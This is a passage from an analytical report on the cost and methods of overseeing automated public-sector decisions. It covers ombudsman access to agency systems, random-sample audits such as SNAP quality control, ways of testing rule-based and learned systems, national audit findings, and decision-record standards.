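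The office did not say how many complaints were written with AI or estimate how much extra time they take. It relied on what investigators had noticed, and they are more likely to recognise a chatbot's writing in a rambling complaint that cites nonexistent statutes than in a short, accurate one. The average AI-written complaint may therefore be better than investigators think.

If a fifth of the 17,405 complaints in New South Wales were AI-written and each of those took an extra half-hour, they would add roughly 1,740 hours of work a year, slightly more than one full-time investigator's workload. An office could probably absorb that, but a doubling in the number of complaints would be much harder to deal with.

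AI could also improve complaints, particularly those about automated decisions. A job seeker who asked a chatbot about a cancelled payment might learn that the Act uses the word "may", which makes cancellation discretionary, and base the complaint on that. But the chatbot might just as easily invent a section of the Act, and an investigator would have to check whether it exists.

### Direct access to agencies' systems

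An overseer that relies on written questions gets only what the agency chooses to send. During the Robodebt investigations, two departments gave the federal ombudsman incomplete answers and withheld key documents, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*. InnovationAus reports that the withheld documents included advice explicitly doubting the scheme's legal basis. This was not an offence, because the ombudsman's office had asked for the information instead of using its power to demand it.

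Australia changed the law after the royal commission. Since 15 February 2025, department heads have had to use their "best endeavours" to see that their staff help the ombudsman. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* gives the date, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024* gives the standard. The same law introduced remote access to electronic records, for example through a user account and password, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

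A Senate committee's report, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), recommended that the government clarify the purpose of this access by stating that the ombudsman could use it to search independently for information relevant to an investigation. Investigators who can search for themselves depend much less on asking exactly the right question.

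In the cost model, this access mainly reduces c, because an investigator can open a claimant's record in minutes instead of waiting weeks for a copy. It reduces F less, because someone still has to learn what the database fields mean.

The committee's wording also ties the search to an investigation. Standing access would let an office search before it suspected anything, which would make real patrols possible. It would also let staff browse the records of millions of people who had never complained, so a parliament might reasonably want strict limits and a log of every search.

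### Sharing technical staff

Several bodies examined the aged-care tool, or were due to, at about the same time. They included the ombudsman, the Senate committee and the Inspector-General of Aged Care, whose *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) reported flaws in the tool that July. The audit office lists the assessment system as a possible audit, and the independent review is still to come.

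Each body has to understand the same software. To use invented figures, if five bodies spend 3,000 hours each, they use 15,000 hours. If a shared team does the common work once in 3,000 hours and each body spends another 500 on its own questions, the total is 5,500. The saving would be large on most plausible figures, because F is largely the same whoever does the work.

A shared team could also hire specialists who wouldn't have enough work in one small office. The monitoring body that the royal commission recommended might serve as that team.

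Sharing a team has drawbacks. Secrecy rules often stop overseers from passing on the evidence they collect. If the team misreads the software, every report that relies on its work repeats the mistake. Offices would also have to agree on whose case came first. One compromise is to share a factual description of the system, like the one the NSW Ombudsman and Revenue NSW agreed on, and let each office draw its own conclusions.

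### Making agencies report their errors

The cheapest way for an overseer to learn of an error is for the agency to report it. Services Australia took more than two years to tell the federal ombudsman about income apportionment, and the employment department was also slow to report the unlawful cancellations.

A law could require agencies to report an error within 30 days of finding good reason to suspect it, if it is likely to affect more than, say, 100 people. The duty to assist the ombudsman doesn't clearly require this, since it is about helping the office with its work rather than reporting errors unprompted.

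The wording of the duty would matter a great deal. The employment department had legal advice about a risk for months before it accepted that there was an error, so a duty that begins only when an agency is certain would have changed little. If the threshold is too low, agencies will report every software defect and the ombudsman will have to sort through the reports. Officials might also avoid seeking legal advice if a doubtful answer would trigger the duty.

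### Paying for review out of the automation budget

A government could set aside a fixed share of what it spends on an automated system for outside review. The audit office notes that Australia's 2025–26 budget provided $53.2 million for the digital side of the new aged-care law, including the assessment system. One per cent of that, $532,000, would pay for about 6,200 hours of work, or four investigators for a year, at the $85.17 hourly rate the government used in its analysis of income apportionment.

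That would more than cover the 3,000 hours in the invented example, and would probably also have paid for second assessments of some older people. Because the money would grow with spending on automation, it would help when software increases the number of decisions but not the number of reviewers.

Parliament should provide the money, because a department that paid its own reviewer could threaten to stop paying. Spending on a system is also a poor measure of its risk. A spreadsheet that costs almost nothing to build can miscalculate thousands of payments, and one per cent of that cost wouldn't pay for a day of review.

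### Article 77 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to give some overseers access through Article 77 of its AI Act, which covers public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality. These bodies may request any documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems, including those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights have been infringed, the body can ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a test of the system.

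Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by November 2024. Ireland named nine, including its Ombudsman, its Ombudsman for Children and its human rights commission.

The right to request a test may be the most useful part, since Australia's federal ombudsman has no express power to request one. This right could also move much of the technical cost to an authority with its own specialists, somewhat as a shared team would.

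But the power depends on documents that companies and agencies must first write. Under the original Act, most of the duties to write them were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties for these systems until as late as December 2027, which would also delay the documents.

Funding is another weakness. The Act requires member states to give adequate resources to the authorities that enforce it, but has no equivalent requirement for the bodies listed under Article 77. An equality body with no engineers can obtain a technical file but be unable to understand it.

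The Act also isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, which excludes a lot of the software in this field. Most of Revenue NSW's selection rules would probably fall outside it, and the aged-care algorithm might too. For systems outside the Act, an ombudsman would have to rely on national law.

### Whether systemic work crowds out complainants

An ombudsman who assigns the best investigators to study software for a year has fewer people to help complainants with urgent problems, such as a stopped benefit. At 10 hours a complaint, the 3,000 hours needed to understand one system would cover 300 complaints.

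A systemic report may also do nothing for the people who prompted it. For example, the NSW Ombudsman's final report on garnishee orders recommended no refunds. People with unusual problems fare worst, because a study of a common error won't cover their cases.

The usual reply is that one investigation can help far more people than it displaces. A finding that corrects 5,000 decisions justifies 3,000 hours of work. An investigation can also prevent complaints. Complaints about garnishee orders fell sharply after Revenue NSW changed its practices, although it isn't certain how much of the fall was due to the investigation.

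This reply assumes that agencies act on what they are told, which they sometimes do. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak Volume 13* (2026) reports that Australia's disability insurance agency accepted 12 of 14 recommendations about its handling of requests for assistive technology, and had carried out all 12. But the ACT Ombudsman's *Did they do what they said they would* (2022) followed up 73 recommendations made to eight agencies and found that the agencies had implemented only 32.

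If the 3,000-hour investigation has only a 44 per cent chance of leading to a correction, the error must affect nearly 700 people for the investigation to help as many people, on average, as the 300 individual cases. Many automated errors affect more people than that. But the comparison counts everyone equally, and a person with no income may need help far more than someone who lost $30.

Separate teams, like those at the federal ombudsman's office, partly protect each kind of work from the other. The teams can't be entirely separate, because the systemic investigators depend on complaints to decide where to look. If an office stops answering individuals, people will eventually stop writing to it, and its investigators will have to find faulty systems without their complaints.

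## Auditing samples and testing whole systems

Overseers who don't wait for complaints still can't check every decision, but they can check a random sample or test the system that made the decisions. Checking a sample shows roughly how often decisions are wrong, whatever the cause. Testing the system can reveal a fault in the rules or code before anyone reviews a claimant's file.

### The chance of catching an error

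Suppose a share p of an agency's decisions is wrong and an auditor picks n decisions at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of picking at least one wrong decision is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the chance that someone complains. For a 95 per cent chance of picking an error, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, which gives:

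n = log 0.05 / log (1 − p)

When errors are rare, n is close to 3 / p. The last column of this table assumes that a review takes 10 hours, as it did in the invented example of Ruth's benefit cut when the records were complete.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one error | Hours at 10 hours a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
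| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size needed, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. An auditor needs to sample about 299 decisions whether the agency made 40,000 or ten million. But the ten investigators in the earlier example, who have 15,000 hours a year between them, would need two years to look for an error that affects one decision in a thousand.

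An auditor who checks 299 decisions and finds nothing wrong can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the agency made ten million decisions, up to 100,000 of them could still be wrong.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If checkers notice only 70 per cent of errors, they need to check about 427 decisions instead of 299. If they share the agency's misreading of the law, as the quality checkers did in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, they will miss the resulting errors however large the sample is.

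Random samples are especially poor at finding faults in rare kinds of decision. The framework's software unlawfully cancelled about 36 payments a month, while advocates estimated that people were receiving more than five suspension notices a minute. An auditor who drew 299 decisions at random from the cancellations and suspensions combined would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including even one of those cancellations. An auditor who knew the law and sampled cancellations separately could have found the fault in the first file.

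### Estimating how many decisions were wrong

Auditors can also use a sample to estimate an error rate. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share p, in a random sample of n, is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Services Australia examined 970 debts and found that 63 per cent had used income apportionment, its unlawful method of spreading earnings across fortnights. If the 970 were a random sample of the 5.5 million potentially affected debts, the 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 970), or about 3 percentage points. Between about 3.3 million and 3.6 million debts would then have used the method. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

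The selection was only partly random. According to Services Australia's internal report on the exercise, released under freedom of information law, staff drew 1,000 debts, randomly choosing 750 that began between 2003 and 2010 and 250 that began between 2010 and 2020.

Splitting a sample by period is a sensible way to cover the older years, but the results then need reweighting to match the real mix of debts. Suppose apportionment affected 70 per cent of the older debts and 42 per cent of the newer ones. A sample with three older debts for every newer one would give a rate of 63 per cent. If the real debts were split evenly between the periods, the true rate would be 56 per cent, well outside the margin of error. Debts from before 2003 could not be selected, and there must be many of them, since the average debt is 19 years old.

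The margin also leaves out mistakes by the staff who reviewed the cases. Quality checkers looked at 722 initial findings on whether and how apportionment had affected a case, and 217 (30 per cent) needed correcting. They also found 194 mistakes in 506 recalculations (38 per cent). They corrected what they found, but they checked only some of the initial findings of staff who had shown they were proficient, so some mistakes probably remain.

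Mistakes like these can badly distort the average of a small sample. In emails about an earlier exercise, Services Australia (2023) reported on 29 August that seven recalculated debts had risen by an average of $7,159. Checkers then found that three recalculations were wrong, including one showing an increase of $25,779. On 31 August the average was $621 across nine debts.

The earlier exercise covered possible debts that the agency had not yet assessed. Of the 764 that involved employment income, 600 (about 79 per cent) had used apportionment by 5 September. That figure and the later 63 per cent could both be right, because they describe different groups.

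The choice of which group to sample also determines whose losses are counted. The agencies at first refused to sample debts that a tribunal had already decided. They also refused to sample underpayments, because the law limits how far back arrears can go. Anderson, the federal ombudsman, replied that other compensation schemes might help the people affected, and that the agencies shouldn't rule out a remedy without finding out how much harm those people had suffered. So the second exercise added 150 tribunal decisions and 1,000 cases in which the agency had paid or owed arrears. Someone who was underpaid and never had their payment corrected still wouldn't appear, because they would have neither a debt nor an arrears record.

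### What the Australian sample cost

Forty-six staff worked on the second exercise. Average times varied by type of case, from 35 to 78 minutes for an investigation and from 56 minutes to three and a half hours for a recalculation. The 2,150 investigations and 457 recalculations therefore took roughly 1,700 to 4,400 hours, excluding quality checks, or one to three years' work for one person. Recalculating every affected debt would have taken at least 26 million hours.

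The government's impact analysis put a simple recalculation at 7.5 hours, including any contact with employers and banks. In the sample, staff contacted nobody and recalculated a debt only if the evidence was on file. The whole job took an average of four and a half hours for the slowest type of case. Debts with good records might therefore take noticeably less time than the official figure, although quality checks would add some back.

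Finding the evidence took longer than using it. Staff ordered paper files for 893 people from the archives and waited 12 weeks for them to arrive. The archives had no records in 20 cases.

The exercise gave the government a fair idea of the typical error, but it didn't identify the people affected outside the sample. Until officials open the file for any other debt, they know only that there is around a 63 per cent chance it used apportionment. Services Australia's report suggested sorting the remaining debts into those highly likely, somewhat likely and highly unlikely to be affected, using features such as how often the person was paid. This would help officials decide which files to open first, but a person in the "highly unlikely" group might still have lost money.

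### A permanent sample: food benefits in the United States

Australia drew its samples after discovering a problem, whereas the United States samples its main food benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), every month. State caseworkers decide SNAP claims with the help of eligibility software and data matching, so the decisions are partly automated.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2023* describes how each state reviews a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits and another of households whose benefits it refused, suspended or ended. Federal staff then review some of the same cases again and use the results to calculate the official error rates. Together, the states check about 50,000 current cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to the agency's *SNAP Quality Control*.

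The reviewers check the facts as well as the arithmetic, and they interview the household. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) notes that they spend much longer on each case than the original caseworkers did and often have data that caseworkers lack.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2026) revised its estimates of this work when it asked for comments on the reviewers' worksheet. PolicyRisk's *USDA Seeks Input on SNAP Quality Review Worksheet* and PolicyRisk's *USDA Updates SNAP Negative Case Review Form Schedule* give the figures for the two samples:

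| Sample | Cases a year | State staff hours per case | Total state hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households receiving the benefit | 46,418 | About 8.4 | 391,007 |
| Benefits refused, suspended or ended | 38,303 | 3.15 | About 121,000 |

Together this takes about 512,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 340 people at 1,500 hours each. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60 with overheads, which is only a guess, the states spend about $31 million a year. That is roughly 0.3 per cent of the $11.1 billion that the states and the federal government spent on running the programme in 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program State Activity Report FY 2023* (2025). The federal rechecks cost extra, and each household in the first sample spends about half an hour being interviewed. Reviewing all 22.3 million households once a year, at the same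 8.4 hours each, would take about 125,000 staff.

The rules on sample size show how little the required number of reviews depends on the total number of households. Under the federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a state with 60,000 or more households must review at least 1,020 current cases a year if its sampling plan includes a required statement. California, with about three million households, has the same minimum as a state with 60,000. Wyoming, with about 14,000, has a minimum of roughly 320.

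USDA (2026) announced in June that the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62 per cent. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefit dollars, so the two don't cancel out. In an example from FRAC, a state pays out $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 of that to ineligible households, overpays eligible households by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, so its error rate is 6 per cent.

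The payment error rate leaves out some errors and includes some that cost nobody anything. Reviewers ignore discrepancies below a threshold, currently $58. According to FRAC, they count a case as an error if a landlord's form has no phone number on it, even if the household received the right amount. The rate also excludes people wrongly refused the benefit. The second sample covers them, and its error rate was 44.52 per cent in 2023, but this includes procedural faults as well as wrong outcomes.

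From October 2027, states with a measured error rate of 6 per cent or more could have to pay part of the benefits themselves, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a sample of 320 and a true rate of 6 per cent would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The real margin will differ because the rate is measured in dollars, but a small state with a true rate below 6 per cent could plausibly be measured above it by chance.

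States also have a reason to find fewer errors in their own samples, and some have apparently acted on it. After reviews of the states' quality control, USDA published no national error rates for 2015 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* reports that in 2017 the Justice Department reached settlements with three state agencies accused of falsifying their data. USDA's inspector general suggested that federal staff or a third party review the cases instead of the states, if this was worth the cost, but the states still do the first review.

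Even with these problems, a permanent sample is valuable for overseeing automated decisions. FRAC observes that the largest rises in error rates often follow the faulty launch of a new eligibility system. A state that compares its monthly results before and after a launch may notice such a rise even if nobody suspected the software. The state must also correct the errors it finds in the sample by repaying households that received too little and recovering overpayments. But households outside the sample with the same error have to wait for someone to trace the cause.

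### Four ways to test a system

To trace a cause, an auditor has to test the system itself. Four methods are useful, and Ruth's hypothetical benefit illustrates them. The benefit pays up to $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $190.

The auditor can compare the system's rules with the statute, section by section. This could reveal that the agency was still using last year's $180 threshold, or that the law required an official's judgment but the process didn't allow for it. The comparison won't show whether the programmers implemented the rules correctly.

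To find that out, the auditor can run invented test cases. Incomes of $0, $190, $192, $1,390 and $1,500 should give payments of $600, $600, $599, $0 and $0. If the programmers forgot to stop the payment at zero, the last result will be minus $55. The best test cases are on either side of a limit or have missing information, such as a date of birth.

Testers can't try every case, because even twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and Revenue NSW's garnishee software had over 130 rules. Testers also have to take the expected results from the law. If they take them from the agency's own business rules, the software can pass every test and still be unlawful.

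Rebuilding the calculation independently is more thorough than a replay, which uses the original rules and so repeats any fault in them. A programmer who hasn't seen the agency's code writes a new version from the Act, runs it on the real data and looks into every difference. This covers every combination that has come up and produces a list of the people whose payments don't match. But it works only if the agency kept the data, and it will miss an error if both programmers misread the Act in the same way.

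The auditor can also compare outcomes across groups, such as men and women or people in different regions. For example, First Nations people were heavily over-represented among those affected by Australia's unlawful cancellations. An auditor who saw such a gap would have reason to investigate, but would not know whether it came from the software, the employment providers or differences in people's circumstances. The comparison also requires data on which group each person belongs to, which an agency may not hold.

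| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the rules with the statute | Misread or outdated law, missing human judgment | Coding faults, wrong data |
| Run invented cases | Coding faults, badly handled limits | Combinations nobody tried, misread law |
| Rebuild the calculation | Coding faults in any real case | Wrong data, a misreading that both programmers share |
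| Compare outcomes across groups | Uneven treatment, including by a learned model | Errors that affect every group equally |

A learned model has no written rule to compare or rebuild, so auditors rely more on its results. They can compare its predictions with what turned out to be true, as with the accuracy figure that New South Wales' auditors reported for Revenue NSW's vulnerability model. But a single accuracy figure can mislead. If one debtor in ten is vulnerable, a model that classes nobody as vulnerable is right 90 per cent of the time. Auditors need separate counts of the vulnerable people the model missed and the others it flagged by mistake.

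### What national auditors have done

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide called *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. It includes a catalogue of suggested checks and a tool for making questionnaires, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof.

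Britain's National Audit Office considers older rule-based systems familiar, because auditors can usually see how they work. To audit machine-learning models, auditors need new skills: they must understand the principles behind the models, the common programming languages and cloud services. The office also warns that developers may aim for a good score on one measure and neglect legality or fairness, and that public bodies often buy models they don't know how to maintain.

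People with these skills are hard to hire. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, report that fewer than 1 per cent of American graduates specialising in AI choose government jobs. Audit offices compete with the rest of government to hire them.

The Dutch office went on to audit real systems. It first wrote a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics, and tried it on three algorithms, ranging from decision trees to facial recognition. In *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues recommend teams with a mix of skills, because each algorithm is part of a larger process that different staff use at different stages. Lawyers, data scientists and others needed several meetings to agree on what "bias" and "algorithm" meant.

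About sixteen months after publishing the framework, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on nine more algorithms. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The three were systems for deciding whether someone is medically fit to drive, matching traffic fines to number plates, and checking benefit payments. Among the failures, the police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen, and the office for identity data couldn't verify for itself that bought-in software judged passport photographs correctly.

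The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so the results don't show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms fail. They also looked mainly at whether each organisation had its system under control. The agency that awards housing benefit, for instance, fell short on IT controls. This created a real danger that someone without permission would change the data, but it doesn't show that any tenant received the wrong amount. Equally, the fitness-to-drive system could pass the audit and still turn down a driver because a doctor had ticked the wrong box.

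The Netherlands Court of Audit called the reactions of two of the organisations, the police and the migration service, particularly worrying. It also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has its own risks, because staff must do more by hand and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. According to its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent were in the public register. Many of the systems were experiments, so not all would need a full audit, but covering all of them at nine systems per audit would take 49 audits.

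The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies, which had made 148 million decisions about people and firms in 2019. Of these, 121 million were fully automated, and none used AI. The auditors then examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits in detail.

The auditors found that automation had sped up decisions without raising administrative costs, and had made treatment somewhat more equal because every case went through the same automatic checks. The agencies tested their IT systems methodically, but they did far too little to find out whether the automated decisions were correct, and their manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate. In some cases they also had no clear, readable record of how the automated decisions were made. The auditors recommended that all three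 agencies follow up their automated decisions for accuracy.

The staff time needed for that follow-up depends more on the number of processes than on the number of decisions. The 13 agencies had 112 automated processes. Checking 299 decisions from each process would mean about 33,500 reviews. At 10 hours each, these would take one person 223 years. Many of the decisions must be simple, though, and at one hour each the reviews would take 22 years. Even at 10 hours each, the work would require an average of about 17 full-time staff per agency for a year. The agencies could manage that, but an audit office probably couldn't do it for them.

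### Whether system audits can replace individual review

If one test can cover millions of decisions, an overseer might reasonably ask why anyone should still review single cases.

Testing the system is usually the better way to find errors that share a cause, and rebuilding the calculation can also identify the people affected. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, one legal check would have exposed all the unlawful cancellations, but a random sample would probably have missed them.

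It isn't always cheaper, however. In the invented example, investigators needed 3,000 hours to understand a system, almost the same time as checking 299 decisions at 10 hours each. In that time, testing the system might reveal a fault and everyone it harmed. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, checking the sample will find only about three errors, but these could be of any kind, including ones nobody would have thought to test for.

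Ruth's case is harder for the argument, because the software correctly calculated her payment from an income figure that her employer had mistyped. The rules matched the statute, the software would have passed all the invented test cases, and an independent program would have given the same payment. A comparison between groups wouldn't have revealed a single typing error. If the agency made 40,000 decisions, a random sample of 299 would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including hers. Her complaint was by far the most likely way to find the mistake.

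Mistakes about the facts may account for a large share of the errors in means-tested benefits. The Congressional Research Service reported that recipients' errors caused about 62 per cent, by value, of the SNAP overpayments that American states sought to recover in 2016, and agencies' errors caused about 28 per cent. These figures exclude overpayments that states didn't try to recover, and they don't show how many agency errors came from software. But a test of the rules would have missed most of the recipients' errors.

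The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning and may refer to a self-assessment or to a rigorous review by outsiders. A claimant told that the system passed its audit therefore learns very little unless the agency also says what the auditors tested.

Tests of the data can narrow the gap. An auditor could list everyone whose reported income almost doubled for two fortnights and then returned to its old level. The list would include Ruth and many people who had worked extra shifts, so someone would have to phone or check payslips. That still means reviewing cases individually, but only a few hundred suspicious ones instead of 40,000. The test works only if the agency kept the mistyped figure, since otherwise Ruth's income will look steady.

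## Records that make later review cheaper

In Ruth's invented case, one overwritten income figure added 19 hours to the investigator's work. Storing the old figure would have cost the agency almost nothing. But an agency has to choose what to keep before it knows which decisions will go wrong.

### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if its records let an outsider assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They took the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. Judges ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing else, relied on accurate facts, and made the decision personally. A reviewer can ask the same questions about an automated decision, often without knowing how the model works.

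The framework has four stages, divided into twelve steps. The examples in the last column are for an imaginary benefit system.

| Stage | Steps | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Define the problem, assess the impact, buy the system | Legal advice, the reasons for automating, a contract that makes the vendor answer auditors' questions |
| Model building | Collect data, prepare it, train the model, test it | Where the data came from, who chose each threshold and why, test results |
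| Decision-making | Deploy the system, use it, follow the consequences | The inputs and output for each claimant, what the official did, letters and payments |
| Investigation | Audit the system, disclose information | Faults found, repairs made, what the agency gave to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about machine learning. For a rule-based system, the second stage would be writing the rules and testing them against the law.

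In the cost model, records from commissioning and model building mostly reduce F, the cost of understanding the system. For example, Revenue NSW had no legal advice on whether it could automate its bank orders, so the ombudsman had to commission some. Records of individual decisions mostly reduce c, the cost of each further case. Records of earlier investigations can reduce both, because the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

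A good record is accurate, relevant to the people who will use it, proportionate to what they need to know, and comprehensible to them. An accurate record must also be complete enough not to mislead. If Ruth's file contained the software's calculation but didn't show that the official approved 300 cuts in four minutes, an investigator might blame the software alone.

The tests can conflict. A more complete record may be less proportionate, and a technical log that suits a programmer may be useless to a tribunal. Cobbe and colleagues leave agencies to settle these conflicts case by case. This is sensible, but it gives officials little guidance on how to design a database.

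They are firmer about recording what actually happens. A procedures manual might require officials to check each income figure before approving a cut, but only a record of their actions would show whether they did.

### Explanations, source code and complete logs

An agency could correctly tell Ruth that it cut her payment because her reported income rose to $940 and the benefit falls as income rises. This wouldn't help her much unless the agency also told her that the figure came from the tax office, so that she knew whom to ask for a correction. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often begin outside the model, for example in an agency's purpose for using it. They also object that explanations can leave the person affected to find the error.

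Published source code is useful for reviewing Ruth's case only if her record identifies the version that ran in March.

Logging everything can produce more data than an investigator could search without software. Revenue NSW's software used more than 120 data items about each debtor and reassessed everyone daily. Saving all of these items each day would produce over four billion values a year for every 100,000 debtors, and most would be identical to the day before. The log could still omit the reason an official approved an order.

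### A minimal record for one decision

A useful record of a single decision can be short. This table shows a possible entry for Ruth. The dates and section number are invented.

| Field | Ruth's entry | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 2.14 pm | Which law applied? Had the employer's correction arrived? |
| Rule version | Income rules 7.3 | Which copy of the rules should the investigator replay? |
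| Legal basis | Section 40(2), which requires an official to be satisfied that the income figure is reliable | Did the process include every step the law required? |
| Inputs and their sources | Income of $940, received from the tax office on 10 March; previous figure $490 | Was the figure right, and who can confirm it? |
| Output | Payment cut from $450 to $225 | Does a replay give the same result? How much did Ruth lose? |
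| Human action | Official 58 approved a batch of 300 in four minutes and opened no files | Did anyone make the judgment the law required? |
| Notice | Letter sent on 13 March, giving "change in income" as the reason | Could Ruth have known what to challenge? |

Each decision's entry can be short because it refers to records that the agency stores only once. If 40,000 decisions used version 7.3 of the rules, the agency needs one copy of that version, along with its settings, its test results and a program that can still run it. If the agency deletes that copy, the version number in each entry is useless to a reviewer.

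When the employer corrects Ruth's income in April, the system should add a new entry and leave the March entry unchanged. This would have prevented most of the extra work in her case.

Recording the legal basis for each rule is useful even if nobody complains. If an agency links each rule to the section of the Act it depends on, it can find every affected rule when parliament amends that section. In 2022, such a search might have led Australia's employment department to the cancellation process when "must" became "may" in the Act, though someone would still have had to work out what the change meant for the software.

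Some schemes need an extra field in their records. If Australian officials had recorded how each debt was calculated, a database search could have listed the debts based on income apportionment. However, they apparently saw nothing wrong with the method, so they may not have thought it worth recording.

An agency must also decide what counts as a decision. A log of notices sent would have had no entry for the New South Wales driver whose suspension notice never went out. To catch such cases, the system has to record that it considered a person and did nothing, at least when a legal duty or deadline applied to them.

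### What the seven fields leave out

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a demanding standard for records of decisions that required some judgment. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work it out again, and challenge it. The record must also be true, and it must make clear which parts of the decision, if any, can't be repeated and why.

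Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do without each answer. The seven fields in Ruth's entry roughly cover five of them: what someone claimed, the evidence, who decided, the rule, and the result. The other five need information beyond those fields.

| Question | A possible answer in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Her reported income almost doubled in a fortnight and nobody had confirmed it |
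| What does the decision not establish? | That Ruth misreported her income |
| What must stay true for the decision to hold? | The tax office's figure remains $940 |
| Can someone work the decision out again? | Yes for the payment, no for the official's judgment |
| How can someone challenge it? | Send a payslip to the agency's review team |

The third answer could have made Ruth's complaint unnecessary. If the software had recorded that the March cut depended on the $940, the employer's correction could have prompted someone to reopen the decision and repay her.

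An agency doesn't need to answer all ten questions for every decision. Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough when nothing was in doubt, such as when software subtracts one date from another under an agreed rule. This suits high-volume schemes, but an agency may be wrong about which of its decisions involve no judgment, as Revenue NSW's bank orders show.

Brandes also wants the person or body making a decision to write the record at the time. A reader can't easily tell an honest note written later from an excuse. Under a similar rule, American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

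A computer can do only part of the checking. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions, each with a single defect. The basic format check rejected the 51 versions with a required part missing and accepted the other 113, which had defects such as blank answers or contradictory dates. Three further checks caught those, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the test doesn't measure how often the checks would work on an agency's files.

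In two other invented records, the errors differ in how easily a reviewer could find them. In one, Brandes rewrote a split vote as unanimous, and the record passed every check because nothing in a consistent false record shows that it is false. In the other, a system had misapplied its own rule. That record also passed, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence. A good record can therefore make a wrong decision much cheaper to find, although it can't prevent one.

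### Legal duties and guidance

Finland has some of the clearest legislation, and an ombudsman helped bring it about. In 2019, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin investigated complaints about automated tax assessments. She found that the tax administration's process lacked a proper legal basis and that it was unclear which official was responsible for a decision.

Under rules that took effect in May 2023, a Finnish authority may fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made that judgment. People must write the decision rules in advance, so authorities cannot use learned models for this purpose. Before using an automated process, the authority has to document it, check its quality and formally decide to adopt it. It must also tell people that their decision was automated, and they can generally ask a human to reconsider it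 free of charge. An overseer therefore starts with a description of the system and the name of whoever is responsible for it, both of which took a long time to establish in some Australian cases.

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to follow a Treasury Board directive that requires them to assess a system's impact before using it, publish the results and document the system's decisions. The assessment questionnaire asks whether the system keeps an audit trail of its decisions, whether the trail identifies the authorised decision-maker, and whether the department logs changes to the system. Good answers can lower the system's risk score, and departments have lighter duties for lower-risk systems. This gives them a reason to build the records early, although they fill in the questionnaire themselves.

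The Commonwealth Ombudsman's March 2025 guide gives Australian agencies similar advice about audit trails. The guide isn't binding, unlike some other rules. As Brandes notes, if a federal Act requires written reasons, the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires those reasons to include the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence.

The Australian government is still planning a general legal framework for automated decisions, which the Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on it in November 2024. For now, an agency's duties depend on general records law and the Act that governs each scheme.

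### The European Union's postponed logs

The EU's AI Act contains detailed logging duties, but they don't yet apply. When they do, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and the bodies that use them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

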